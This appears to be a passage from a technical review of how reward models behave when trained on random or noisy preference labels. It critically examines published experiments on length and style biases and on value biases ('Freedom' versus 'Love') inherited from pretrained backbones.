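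Memorisation also seems to be less concentrated in late layers than the image experiments suggest. In *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, Dankers and Titov (2024) fine-tuned four pretrained language models on 12 classification tasks with 15% of the labels changed, then replaced some of their layers with layers from models trained on the correct labels. Replacing any one of the 12 layers usually removed less than 15% of the memorised errors. In the two tasks they examined in detail, they had to replace 7 to 10 layers to remove all the errors. Early layers generally mattered more than late ones, although late layers mattered relatively more on tasks where the models generalised well.

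There is little evidence on what pretrained language models learn from entirely random labels. As a control, *Relational Schemata in BERT Are Inducible, Not Emergent* (2025) shuffled all the labels and trained BERT to sort pairs of concepts into three types of relation. Accuracy stayed near one third. A two-dimensional map of BERT's internal states showed no clear structure, whereas training on true labels did produce clear structure. Such a map could easily miss a preference for some feature unrelated to the relations.

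### What carries over to reward models

A reward model usually sees each label only once, so it has little opportunity to memorise individual random labels. The network that Zhang and colleagues trained began to fit its random labels only after several passes, and it could do so because the labels stayed the same each time. In a single pass, a reward model learns mainly the accidental patterns that many pairs share.

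Storage capacity is unlikely to limit memorization of random labels. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) estimates that language models can store 3.5 to 3.6 bits per parameter. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, studied LoRA, which freezes the model and trains a small set of added weights, called an adapter. On a model with half a billion parameters, an adapter with 550,000 weights stored about 1.2 million bits of random text. Each coin-flip label is one bit, so the 160,800 labels in Wu's training set would need only about an eighth of that, if labels are as easy to store as text. But the adapter stored that much text only after about 320 passes over its data.

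The alignment proof assumes starting weights that favour no direction. Pretrained weights don't meet this assumption, so the proof doesn't cover the usual case, in which the backbone is trained along with the head. It should still apply to a randomly initialised head on a frozen backbone if the differences between the two answers' internal states, which average zero, follow a bell curve, though this extension is a deduction.

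Comparisons also restrict what a reward model can memorise. An image classifier can memorise any set of labels, but a reward model gives each answer a single score, so it cannot satisfy labels that go in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. If annotators label every pair among three answers by coin flip, the labels form a circle a quarter of the time. With four answers, the chance of at least one circle is 62.5%. For a circle of three, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when all three scores are equal, so these labels pull the scores together, as ties do.

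## What have reward models trained on random labels turned out to prefer?

In two experiments, reward models trained on labels that carried no information tended to give higher scores to longer or more elaborately formatted answers. The tendency was modest, and it is unclear whether training on noise caused it or whether it would appear again in new runs.

### Swapped labels, accuracy and margins

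Wu wanted to know how many of a reward model's training labels could be swapped before the usual checks revealed the problem. At each swap rate, Wu trained two pretrained networks, DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion), for one pass over HH-RLHF. The 8,552 test pairs kept their original labels.

| Swap rate | Fall in DeBERTa's pair accuracy (percentage points) | Pearson correlation between length and score |
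|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.22 |
| 20% | 2.5 | 0.22 |
| 30% | 4.5 | 0.29 |
| 50% | 17.4 | 0.15 |

Moderate noise barely lowered pair accuracy. At a swap rate of 30%, DeBERTa still ranked more than 61% of test pairs correctly, and it fell to chance only at 50%. Wu attributes this stability partly to a growing reliance on surface features such as length. Another, simpler explanation is that uniform swaps shrink all small score differences by the same factor, so pair accuracy falls only when the fitted noise is large enough to reverse some pairs.

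The average margin, which depends on the size of the differences, fell much sooner. Wu fitted an S-shaped curve to the margins and found that they halved at a swap rate of 16.3% for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. In the linear calculation, small differences halve at 25%, where the factor 1 − 2s equals one half. Larger differences halve sooner, at about 15% for a true difference of 3. DeBERTa's result is consistent with this calculation, but Gemma's is not, because no difference halves at a rate above 25%. Wu suggests that larger networks may tolerate more noise. The two networks also differ in architecture, pretraining and learning rate, so size is only one possible reason.

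### Which pairs matter most?

Wu's selective reversals of 30% of the labels also changed how the models ranked test pairs. After the low-margin reversal, DeBERTa disagreed with the clean model (the one trained on unswapped labels) on 40% of test pairs, close to the 44% when half of all labels were swapped at random. After the high-margin reversal, it disagreed on only 23%, against 20% when 30% of labels were swapped at random.

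The conflict with the linear calculation is large. If the clean model's score differences follow a bell curve, the 30% of pairs with the largest differences supply about 78% of the average push towards the clean ordering, and the 30% with the smallest supply about 1.5%. Reversing the pairs with the largest differences should therefore have reversed the ordering.

Wu argues that close calls provide a disproportionate share of what a reward model learns. This has some merit late in training, when correctly ranked pairs with large margins produce only small updates. But a pair with a large margin and a reversed label produces the largest update of all, because the model ranks it opposite to its label. Before anyone relies on the finding, it needs a replication that checks which pairs each condition reversed.

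### Does the noise-trained model rank by length?

Wu writes that at a swap rate of 50%, the model "produces scores ordered by length, not random scores", and supports this in the main text with a correlation between score and length that rises from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.39 at 50%. These two figures are not directly comparable, because the first is a Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line, and the second is a Spearman correlation, which compares only rank orders. The Pearson correlation at 50%, given in the appendix, is 0.15, slightly below the clean model's.

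The Spearman correlation was highest at 50%, so the rank relationship apparently became stronger, though a rise from 0.16 to 0.39 is not a fair measure of how much. Wu explains the low Pearson figure by saying that noise compressed the scores towards zero. Compression alone can't be the reason, because multiplying every score by the same small number leaves a Pearson correlation unchanged. The gap between the two statistics suggests a curved relationship or a few extreme answers. For instance, scores might rise with length among short answers and then level off. The models read at most 512 tokens, which could contribute to this.

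If length and score had a bell-shaped joint distribution, a Spearman correlation of 0.39 would mean that the longer of two answers picked at random from the test set scores higher about 63% of the time. But two such answers usually belong to different prompts. Wu doesn't report how often the longer of two answers to the same prompt scores higher, which is the figure that matters for a reward model. The correlation might arise because conversations that invite long answers receive higher scores whichever answer the model is judging.

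Wu's length result also calls for caution because length was one of 13 surface features examined, including punctuation, question marks and list items, and the most striking of 13 results will often look meaningful by chance. Wu also gives only one correlation per swap rate, based on 17,104 scores, without saying how much it varied between seeds or whether it comes from one model or from scores averaged over several. If it comes from one model, its positive sign is no more informative than a single coin flip.

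### Why did the noisy models agree with the clean one?

At a swap rate of 50%, the models ranked 43.7% of test pairs differently from the clean model, plus or minus 1.5 percentage points, and so agreed with it on about 56%. Chance variation from a test set of 8,552 pairs is only about half a point, so these particular models agreed with the clean model more often than the 50% expected by chance. If the two models' margins follow a bell curve, this agreement corresponds to a correlation of about 0.2 between them.

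A model can agree with the clean model on 56% of the test pairs and still have accuracy near chance. The clean model ranks about two thirds of the pairs correctly, so a second model that agreed with it at that rate, equally often when the clean model was right and when it was wrong, would be only about 52% accurate.

If each run used new coin flips and a new random head, agreement should be above 50% in some runs and below it in others. The small spread suggests that most or all of the runs were on the same side of 50%, so they probably had something in common. They may have shared the same swapped labels, if Wu used one random draw for every seed. But the accidental patterns in a shared draw would be faint, because in 160,800 coin flips the longer answer's win rate typically differs from 50% by only about 0.12 percentage points.

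The random head could also explain some of the agreement. Wu used the same seed numbers at every swap rate, so a clean model and a noisy model with the same seed may have started from identical heads. If the comparison matched models by seed, some agreement could come from that shared start. A third possible explanation is that the backbone favours some answers and continues to do so after both kinds of training. Scoring an untrained model on the same test pairs would help separate these explanations, but Wu reports no such control.

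A shared preference for length could also explain some of the overlap, since the clean model scored longer answers higher too, but it wouldn't explain where the noisy models got that preference. In Wu's Best-of-N test, selecting answers with the 50% model was no better than choosing them at random.

### Random ratings on a seven-level scale

Afsharrad and colleagues ran the second experiment to test how well their training method works with noise. They used HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people compare two answers on a seven-level scale, from −3 (significantly worse) through 0 (about equal) to +3 (significantly better). The reward model was built on a version of Llama-3.1-8B already trained to follow instructions.

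They use a loss with learned thresholds that divide score differences into seven intervals, rather than the Bradley-Terry loss. The loss is low when a pair's score difference falls in the interval that matches its label. To add noise, they replaced 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the labels with levels drawn evenly from the seven. At 100%, the labels carry no information about the answers. The loss is lowest when all answers to a prompt have the same score, as with coin-flip labels, because the thresholds alone can account for the even spread of labels.

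A random level has the wrong winner three times in seven and is a tie once in seven. Ignoring any ties in the original data, replacing half the labels with random levels is therefore equivalent to swapping about 23% of the labels that aren't ties, and replacing 75% is equivalent to swapping about 36%.

The team also tried milder noise that moved labels up or down by one level. Even when they moved every label, average accuracy on one benchmark was 84.6%, compared with 84.3% for clean labels. This is limited evidence of robustness, because a one-level shift cannot reverse a winner. At worst, it turns a slight preference into a tie or a tie into a slight preference.

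The benchmark was the work of Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, who collected 2,985 pairs with verified winners and grouped them into four sections. "Chat" contains ordinary conversation, and "chat hard" contains trick questions and misleading answers. "Safety" tests whether a model prefers refusals to harmful answers without also preferring them to harmless ones. "Reasoning" covers mathematics and code. The results for random labels were:

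| Labels replaced | Chat | Chat hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.1% | 72.8% | 89.7% | 80.4% | 84.3% |
| 25% | 93.0% | 67.8% | 88.5% | 72.2% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 89.4% | 63.6% | 87.8% | 61.9% | 75.7% |
| 75% | 87.2% | 54.8% | 74.3% | 72.4% | 72.2% |
| 100% | 54.2% | 44.1% | 48.0% | 66.8% | 53.2% |

The model still ranked 87% of the chat pairs correctly when only a quarter of the labels were intact. When none were intact, its average was close to 50% on this benchmark and 45.2% on a second one. Afsharrad and colleagues conclude that a model trained entirely on random labels "learns essentially nothing", which is fair as a statement about quality. But an average near 50% can hide consistent preferences that raise accuracy in some sections and lower it in others.

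### What the averages hide

The reasoning score of 66.8% is much too far from 50% to be explained by which pairs happened to be in the benchmark. Lambert and colleagues give the set of 447 mathematics pairs the same weight as the set of 984 code pairs, which covers 164 problems in each of six programming languages. Even if the six versions of each problem are counted as one observation, the standard error is only about 2 percentage points.

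Yet the model probably hadn't learned to reason. In the code pairs, the right and wrong answers often differ by just one or two tokens. If the model was guessing on those, its accuracy on the mathematics pairs must have been about 84%. Those pairs set reference solutions written by people against wrong answers written by a language model, so a model could do well by distinguishing human writing from model writing. A model trained on only random labels also did better on reasoning than one with half its labels intact, which suggests that something other than correctness drives this score.

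The chat-hard score, 44.1%, is about 2.5 standard errors below chance. Chat-hard includes rejected answers that look good but respond to a different prompt, so a preference for polished writing would lower the score. The chat and safety scores are within two standard errors of 50%.

### Easy, normal and hard comparisons

The second benchmark gives a better view of style. For each of 1,327 prompts, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, prepared a right and a wrong answer in three styles: a concise version, a detailed version in plain text, and a detailed version with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. The language model GPT-4o wrote most of the answers. Comparing each right answer with each wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt, which fall into three levels:

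- Easy: the right answer has the more elaborate style.
- Normal: both answers have the same style.
- Hard: the wrong answer has the more elaborate style.

A model with no style preference should do equally well on the easy and hard levels. One that always chose the more elaborate answer would get 100% on easy and 0% on hard. The average of the easy score and 100% minus the hard score therefore shows how often a model prefers the more elaborate answer. The last column below gives this average for the results that Afsharrad and colleagues report.

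| Labels replaced | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average | More elaborate answer preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 86.2% | 68.1% | 41.8% | 65.4% | 72% |
| 25% | 85.7% | 67.7% | 43.0% | 65.5% | 71% |
| 50% | 88.6% | 65.5% | 34.6% | 62.9% | 77% |
| 75% | 76.8% | 61.9% | 40.5% | 59.7% | 68% |
| 100% | 54.2% | 44.2% | 37.1% | 45.2% | 59% |

The model trained on random labels still preferred the more elaborate answer in about 59% of comparisons between different styles, compared with 72% for the model trained on clean labels. Since 50% would mean no preference, most of the clean model's preference for elaborate answers seems to have come from its labels.

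This is an inference from the table, not a conclusion that Afsharrad and colleagues draw. The benchmark also doesn't produce this lean in every model. SOLAR, a chat model that Liu and colleagues tested, scored 57.5% on easy and 69.4% on hard, so it preferred the plainer answer in 56% of mixed comparisons.

Sampling error can't account for the 17-point gap between the easy and hard levels. If we count each prompt only once and give the four subject areas equal weight as the benchmark does, the standard error for each level is at most 1.6 percentage points. The standard error of the difference is then at most 3.2 points, so the gap is more than five standard errors from zero.

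The score of 44.2% on normal comparisons is odder, because the two answers share a style and guessing would give 50%. Length may explain this, since even within one style, wrong answers are longer than right ones in some subject areas. The table compares the average length differences, in tokens, with the accuracy over all nine comparisons of the model trained on pure noise.

| Subject area | Extra length of wrong answer, concise | Plain detailed | Markdown | Accuracy with random labels |
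|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0 | 55 | 66 | 42.6% |
| Safety | 4 | 11 | 53 | 39.8% |
| Mathematics | 2 | 4 | 0 | 48.5% |
| Code | −15 | −5 | −6 | 49.8% |

Accuracy was below 50% in the two areas where wrong answers tended to be longer, and close to 50% where right and wrong answers were about equally long. A mild preference for longer answers would produce both this pattern and the gap between easy and hard.

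However, four subject areas are too few to settle the matter. The chat figure has a standard error of about 4 points, so only the safety result is clearly below chance. That result also has a possible explanation that doesn't involve length. The right answer is a refusal for 284 of the 441 safety prompts, so a model that preferred substantive replies to refusals would lose points there whatever their lengths.

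The reasoning score on *RewardBench* is a further complication. If the human-written solutions were shorter than the model-written ones, the reward model must have preferred shorter answers in that comparison. It may have responded to familiarity, tone or layout, one of which happened to correlate with length in some datasets.

### One run, and how much runs vary

Afsharrad and colleagues used a single random seed for all their experiments, so they trained only one model on fully random labels. The standard errors above measure uncertainty about the test questions. They don't measure how the results would vary with a different random head or set of random labels, and a new run could have favoured concise answers.

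The published tables give some indication of how large such variation can be. For the same method, backbone and clean dataset, the main results list 79.8% on easy and 48.7% on hard, a gap of 31 points, while the baseline for the noise experiment lists 86.2% and 41.8%, a gap of 44 points. The main experiments lasted eight passes over the data and the noise experiments five, so the two results may come from different runs or from different checkpoints (saved versions of a model) of one run. Either way, the gap changed by 13 points with no change in the labels, compared with a total gap of 17 points under pure noise.

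Checkpoint selection could also have given the models a little information about real preferences. The team's general procedure was to keep the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on validation pairs, and the validation labels in the noise experiments were clean. Any information passed on this way was evidently not enough to raise the model trained on fully random labels above chance on the second benchmark.

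In both experiments, longer or more elaborate answers tended to score higher. If the direction were random each time, two results would agree half the time, so the agreement is weak evidence for a general rule. The experiments also measured different things. Only the style comparison from Afsharrad and colleagues compares answers to the same prompt, which is closer to how developers use a reward model, so it counts for more than Wu's length correlation.

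### Other noise experiments

Several other studies of label noise examine related questions but don't answer this one. Singhal and colleagues list a "random" row with 50% accuracy and zero length correlation, but it is a baseline for random guessing, so it isn't evidence that training a reward model on random labels leads to such scores.

Sun and colleagues varied annotation noise over six levels in a study with more than 12,000 training runs across six language models and two datasets. In their model of annotators, the chance of a correct label can range from 50% to 100% and rises with the true difference between the answers. Random labels are the extreme case, where the chance is 50% for every pair. The study aimed to compare ways of training reward models under different conditions, not to describe which answers a model prefers when its labels are useless. Wu cites earlier work by Shen,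 Sharma and Qin in which reward models withstood random label flips at rates below 30 to 40%, where the labels still contain a clear signal.

### How far did the models move from their starting point?

The training settings suggest that the models may have learned very little, so these preferences may not come from training on the random labels.

Wu's single pass over the data, at a batch size of 48, amounts to 3,350 updates. With an optimiser such as Adam, the usual choice for this kind of training, each update changes a weight by at most roughly the learning rate, which peaked at 0.00002 for DeBERTa. Consistent labels can push a weight in the same direction repeatedly, so it could move by several hundredths in total. With coin-flip labels, the steps would go in random directions, and after 3,350 of them the weight would typically be only about 0.001 from where it began. The weights in a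 new head commonly start at a size of around 0.01 or 0.02, so the head would stay close to its random starting values.

The same estimate is more extreme for the other experiment. Training made five passes over the 8,677 training comparisons in HelpSteer2 in batches of 64, or about 680 updates, at a learning rate of 0.000001. Even if every step went in the same direction, no weight would move by more than about 0.0007. That was enough to learn from clean labels, because billions of small changes in the backbone can add up when they reinforce each other. Under random labels, the changes mostly don't reinforce each other, and Afsharrad and colleagues observed that the training metrics barely improved.

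These are rough estimates, and small random changes throughout a large backbone could still affect its scores. But they raise the possibility that the fully random model was close to an untrained one, with an arbitrary head applied to the internal states of an instruction-following Llama. If so, its mild preference for elaborate answers would have existed before training. Neither team reports its models' scores before training, which would be the most direct test.

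## What ordering does the pretrained model supply before any label is used?

An untrained reward model already ranks answers, but the direction of the ranking is arbitrary because its head is random. The underlying language model has more predictable biases and gives some answers a higher probability than others. Reward models built on it tend to share its biases about topics and values, but it is much less clear that a reward model trained on random labels would.

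### A random head on pretrained features

*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) describes a common way to set the head's starting weights. Each weight comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1/√(d + 1), where d is the length of the internal state. For a state of 4,096 numbers, the standard deviation is about 0.016.

Small weights can still produce sizable scores, because the head adds up thousands of terms. If the numbers in the state are typically around 1 in size, an answer's score has a standard deviation of about 1 across random heads. Two answers whose states have a cosine similarity of 0.9 (where 1 means the same direction) would typically differ in score by about 0.45, which gives the higher-scoring answer a 61% predicted chance of being preferred. In the earlier example with 1,000 pairs, fitting noise in one direction typically changed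 score differences by only 0.063.

The random weights are about equally large in every direction, so the ranking depends most on the directions in which answers vary most. If length accounted for 10% of the variance between answers' states, a random head's scores would typically have a correlation with length of about 0.3 or -0.3, with either sign equally likely. For a quality direction with 0.1% of the variance, the correlation would be only about 0.03 in size. These rough hand calculations suggest that an untrained head could easily match the Pearson correlation of 0.15 between length and score that Wu found after training on coin flips.

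Nobody seems to have published scores from a reward model with an untrained head, so the nearest evidence comes from fitting new heads to frozen backbones. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) does this with a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, using 400 to 1,600 labels per benchmark. It compares the results with Skywork's trained 8-billion-parameter reward model, whose scores it only rescales. It evaluates both using the Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, so lower is better.

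| Benchmark | Frozen Qwen features, new head | Trained Skywork reward model |
|---|---|---|
| PPE | 0.198 | 0.210 |
| JudgeBench | 0.366 | 0.372 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.191 | 0.153 |
| RM-Bench | 0.186 | 0.078 |

The comparison isn't entirely fair, since the Qwen model is larger and its head was fitted to labels from each benchmark. Still, a frozen backbone evidently contains a good deal of information about quality, and a head can be fitted to extract some of it with a small number of labels. A random head isn't fitted to anything, so it can't pick out that information. The features also contain other directions. Li and colleagues trained heads without human labels and ended up with one that distinguished human writers from models.

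Prompting an untrained model for a judgment can't replace testing an untrained scalar head, because the judgment comes as text and can depend heavily on the prompt. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), base models judged which of two responses people preferred in a dataset about privacy. They were right 43 to 52% of the time on 200 comparisons, and a policy trained on one model's judgments got worse. But when the prompt included human annotations, that same model, still untrained, became the strongest source of reward in the study.

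### Likelihood as a reward

A language model can also rank answers without a head, by the probability it gives to each one. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, argue that this ranking is already a reward model. They treat the training text as the work of writers who were pursuing some unknown reward, then ask which reward best explains what those writers produced. This approach is called inverse reinforcement learning. With the temperature set to 1, the reward for adding token a to text s is

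reward(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − V(s′)

Here π(a | s) is the model's probability for token a given text s, and s′ is the text with the token added. V(s) is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits, the raw numbers that the model converts into probabilities. Summing the rewards over a whole answer cancels every V except the prompt's, which is the same for all answers to that prompt. The answers therefore rank by total log-probability.

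The argument by Li, Xu and colleagues relies on the assumption that common text is good text. Their theorem guarantees accurate preferences only if the model's probabilities are close to those of an expert who writes nearly optimally for the true reward. Much pretraining text was not written by such an expert. The theorem's error bound also grows with answer length, and they warn that a model trained on this reward might amplify its own biases.

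Total log-probability also favours short answers, because each additional token multiplies the probability by at most 1 and so can never raise the total. The average per token can rise or fall as an answer gets longer, and it may well rise, because later tokens have more context to help predict them. Suppose a 50-token answer averages −1.0 per token and a 200-token answer averages −0.7. The short answer has the higher total (−50 against −140), but the long one has the higher average. A preference for "fluent" text could therefore favour either short or long answers, depending on whether fluency is measured by the total or the average.

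Li, Xu and colleagues did not use the plain total in their experiments. On RM-Bench, the benchmark with concise and detailed versions of each answer, they gave the first token a weight of 1, reduced the weight by 7% with each token, and held it at 0.03 from the 50th token on. In a 300-token answer, the first 49 tokens carry about 65% of the weight. The weighting removes most of the penalty on length, but it also stops the V terms from cancelling. Adding a constant to all the logits at one position changes V without changing any probability, so next-token training doesn't determine V. The weighted reward still depends on V, so the experiment tested a variant of the reward in the proof.

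This weighted reward did well. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the backbone, it ranked 70.2% of the RM-Bench pairs correctly, against 70.1% for the best trained reward model in the comparison. The published scores also allow the same style calculation as in the random-label experiment:

| Method | Backbone | Easy | Hard | More elaborate answer preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted likelihood reward | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 86.9% | 49.4% | 69% |
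| Asking whether an answer is good | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 70.7% | 57.8% | 56% |
| Asking which of two answers is better | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 70.3% | 51.7% | 59% |
| Trained Skywork reward model | Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 46.6% | 71% |

The likelihood reward favoured elaborate answers almost as strongly as the trained reward model did, without being fitted to preference labels. This tendency was much weaker when the same backbone answered questions about the answers, so it is not a fixed property of the backbone. It may not come from pretraining either, because Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has also been trained to behave as a chat assistant and may assign high likelihood to the usual style of chat assistants. Results for the plain total and the per-token average from a model with only pretraining would help separate these explanations.

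The ranking also changes with the prompt. Li, Xu and colleagues tested the reward on preferences from four fields, each time adding a system prompt for one of the fields. The reward matched 77% of academic preferences with the academic prompt, but only 32% with the literature and art prompt, which is well below chance.

Other methods use the probability of a verdict instead of the probability of the answer. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) puts a plus or minus sign after each step of a mathematical solution and uses the model's probabilities for those signs to locate the first mistake. When the researchers scored several solutions in one sequence, marking the first mistake at the same step in every solution could make the score far too high, wherever the real mistakes were, because a repeated pattern makes the next sign easy to predict. They had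 to correct for this.

### Typical text and human annotators

People also tend to prefer text that language models find likely. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and connect it to psychological research showing that people like what is familiar and easy to process. They model the reward behind human labels as

reward = true usefulness + α × log π(answer | prompt)

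plus a noise term that depends only on the prompt. A positive α means that, of two equally useful answers, people prefer the likelier one.

The estimates of α come from 6,874 pairs of answers in HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings. Both answers in each pair had the same correctness rating, and the test was whether the one with the higher average log-probability per token was also rated more helpful. The estimates were 0.57 with probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with those from another base model, GLM-4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. When the difference in likelihood rose from one standard deviation below its mean to one above, an answer's predicted chance of being rated more helpful rose by 17 to 19 percentage points.

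This is good evidence that likelihood and ratings are correlated, but weaker evidence that likelihood causes the higher ratings, because the regression does not control for length. Longer answers may have a higher average likelihood per token, so some of the effect could be a preference for longer answers.

According to *Verbalized Sampling*, optimising a policy against this reward with a KL penalty of strength β raises the original model's probabilities to the power 1 + α/β. When all answers are equally useful, the policy concentrates on the most typical ones. But this formula uses total log-probability, whereas the estimates of α are for the per-token average. With β at 0.1, inserting 0.57 directly would give a power of 6.7. For a 200-token answer, a weight of 0.57 on the average is equivalent to 0.00285 on the total, which gives a power of 1.03. For a ten-token joke, the power would be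 1.57. The policy still favours typical answers, but for long answers the effect is much smaller than inserting 0.57 directly would suggest.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues also measured how often base models give the preferred answer a higher probability. Across five models and four preference datasets, the rate ranged from 51.6 to 61.7%. They conclude that the models have preferences before any preference training, and that later training may amplify them. With 2,500 pairs behind each rate, the lowest, for a small Qwen model on summaries, is within sampling error of 50%. Most of the others are in the high fifties, similar to the accuracy of always choosing the longer answer on the datasets that Singhal and colleagues studied.

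None of this shows that a reward model trained on noise would give likely text higher scores. Typicality bias is a property of the labels, so scrambling them removes it. The head also doesn't receive the answer's probability as an input. The internal state it does receive may contain some record of how predictable the earlier text was, but a random head would be as likely to penalise predictability as to reward it.

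### "Freedom" and "Love"

The best evidence that reward models inherit something from pretraining concerns values. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten public reward models to score every token in their vocabularies as a one-word answer to a question. For "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", a reward model based on Google's Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest. One based on Meta's Llama, which the same developer had trained on the same preference data, scored variants of "Freedom" highest. The choice of base model accounted for 27% of the variance in how much the ten models' token rankings differed.

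In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested whether this was part of a wider pattern. They used a dictionary from psychology that sorts words into agency (individual goals, as in "success" and "skills") and communion (relationships, as in "love" and "friends"). Ten leading reward models, six based on Llama and four on Gemma, scored these words as answers to 54 questions, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst.

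On the positive questions, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The differences had an effect size (the gap between the averages divided by the standard deviation) of 0.40 to 0.43. If the ranks follow bell curves, a rank drawn at random from the higher group would be higher than one from the lower group about 61% of the time. Llama-based models favored agency only relative to Gemma-based models. Their ten highest-scoring tokens still included more communion words than agency words, with averages of 3.67 and 2.33. Gemma-based models had 5 communion words and no agency words in their top ten.

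The pattern reversed on the negative questions. Llama-based models ranked communion words relatively high as the worst thing, so they were not just giving agency words higher scores in every context. Results from a second dictionary, of moral terms, were less consistent. The rankings of words about care reversed in the same way, but Llama-based models ranked words about authority relatively high as both the best and the worst thing. That looks more like a general tendency to score those words highly than an endorsement of authority.

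Christian and colleagues found the same interaction in the language models themselves when they compared the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to 82 agency and communion nouns. It appeared in both the chat and the pretrained-only versions.

### The difference between two models as a reward

To compare the two families over the whole vocabulary, Christian and colleagues treated the difference between two language models as a reward. Suppose reinforcement learning starts from model 1 and maximises a reward minus β times the KL divergence from model 1. The best policy gives each answer its original probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. If model 2 is that policy, one can solve for the reward:

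reward(x, y) = c(x) + β log [π₂(y | x) / π₁(y | x)]

The term c(x) depends only on the prompt x, so it does not affect the ranking of answers y to the same prompt. Almost any pair of models defines such a reward, even if nobody trained one from the other.

Total log-probability automatically falls as an answer gets longer, but this reward can rise or fall. The log-ratio tends to rise with length on text that model 2 wrote, because model 2 on average assigns its own tokens a higher probability than model 1 does, and it tends to fall on text that model 1 wrote. Whether the reward favors longer or shorter answers would therefore depend partly on where the answers came from.

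For single tokens, the log-ratio gives a large score to a token with a probability of one in a trillion under one model and one in a billion under the other, although neither model is likely to generate it. Christian and colleagues therefore multiplied the log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities. To check this measure, they trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "duty", and the measure placed all ten at the top.

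They then applied it to the step from Gemma 2 2B to Llama 3.2 3B. Of 85,517 shared tokens, "Freedom" ranked first and "Love" second from last. The Markdown marker for bold text ranked last. Gemma was much more likely to start a response with that marker, so the comparison reflected a difference in formatting as well as in values. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 chat models, and the gap generally grew with model size.

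### How preference data changes the gap

To control for differences in training, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on the chat versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical data and settings. They used LoRA adapters, the Bradley-Terry loss and two passes over the data. The datasets were a Skywork set of about 77,000 pairs and samples of 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 pairs from Unified Feedback.

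In the Skywork runs, the gap between the two backbones was widest at the first snapshot, narrowed over the first four snapshots and then stayed roughly constant. The first snapshot was taken after 1,000 steps and about 16,000 labelled pairs, so the result doesn't show what either model preferred with an untrained head. Most of the ranking was settled by step 4,000 of 9,578, when the Llama-based model already put about 87% of token pairs in their final order and the Gemma-based model about 92%.

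More data reduced the difference between Llama and Gemma, but Christian and colleagues estimate that this took about 100,000 pairs or more. The source of the data mattered little. The reward model built on Qwen2.5-3B favoured communion even more strongly than Gemma's. Its gap to Llama seemed to widen during training on the Skywork data and remained after 106,000 pairs.

Two public reward models, one based on Llama and one on Gemma, also differed markedly, even though their developers had used more than 630,000 pairs. But the developers had kept the language model's original output layer and added a regulariser, a term in the loss that preserves the model's ability to write text. The regulariser may also have preserved the model's leanings, so this comparison can't show that 630,000 pairs are too few to remove those leanings from a standard reward model.

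The training results come from a single question about the greatest thing ever, apparently with one run per setting, so small differences between dataset sizes may not be reliable. Scoring every token can also give strange answers high scores. At the end of training, the Qwen model's five highest-scoring tokens included "ERCHANTABILITY", a fragment of a word common in software licences.

### Why labels may be needed to bring out the bias

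If the head starts at random, it is hard to explain why reward models inherit values from their pretrained models. Llama's features may separate "Freedom" from "Love" very clearly, but a random head is equally likely to score either word higher. The ten public models came from five developers, and a shared tendency within each model family would be unlikely if it depended on the head's random starting weights.

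A plausible explanation is that the head learns what good answers have in common from ordinary preference comparisons between chat answers, while the backbone's features determine how close "Freedom" and "Love" are to that pattern. The labels seldom compare the two words directly, so their order depends largely on the backbone. This would also explain why more data narrows the gap, as long as the extra data contain relevant comparisons. Christian and colleagues don't test this mechanism, and they write that interpretability tools are needed to show how the values carry over.

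If the explanation is right, coin-flip labels would not bring out the bias. By the earlier symmetry argument, if many Llama-based reward models were trained on coin flips, each starting from a different random head, they would favour communion as often as agency. The match with the language models' own probabilities doesn't change this, because the probability of "Freedom" is computed from the internal state before the word, while the reward head uses the state after it.

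Typicality bias depends on informative labels even more directly, because uniform label noise shrinks it like any other signal. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that even a perfectly estimated preference reward can preserve the bias, because annotators really do prefer typical text, so collecting more labels doesn't remove it. It is therefore better described as a lasting bias than as a default ordering.

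Value biases fit the definition of a default ordering better, because they determine rankings that the labels leave undetermined. They also appear in well-trained reward models wherever the training data provide little information, so they don't require weak labels. If the labels are coin flips, only the arbitrary one of these orderings, from the random head, should remain, to the extent that training hasn't erased it.

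## What is learned when labels are consistent but unrelated to quality?

Unlike random labels, labels that follow a consistent rule train the reward model to keep widening the gap between the two answers' scores. The model learns to score answers by whatever features distinguish the chosen ones from the rejected ones, even if those features have nothing to do with quality. It can end up judging quality no better than an untrained model, or even worse than chance.

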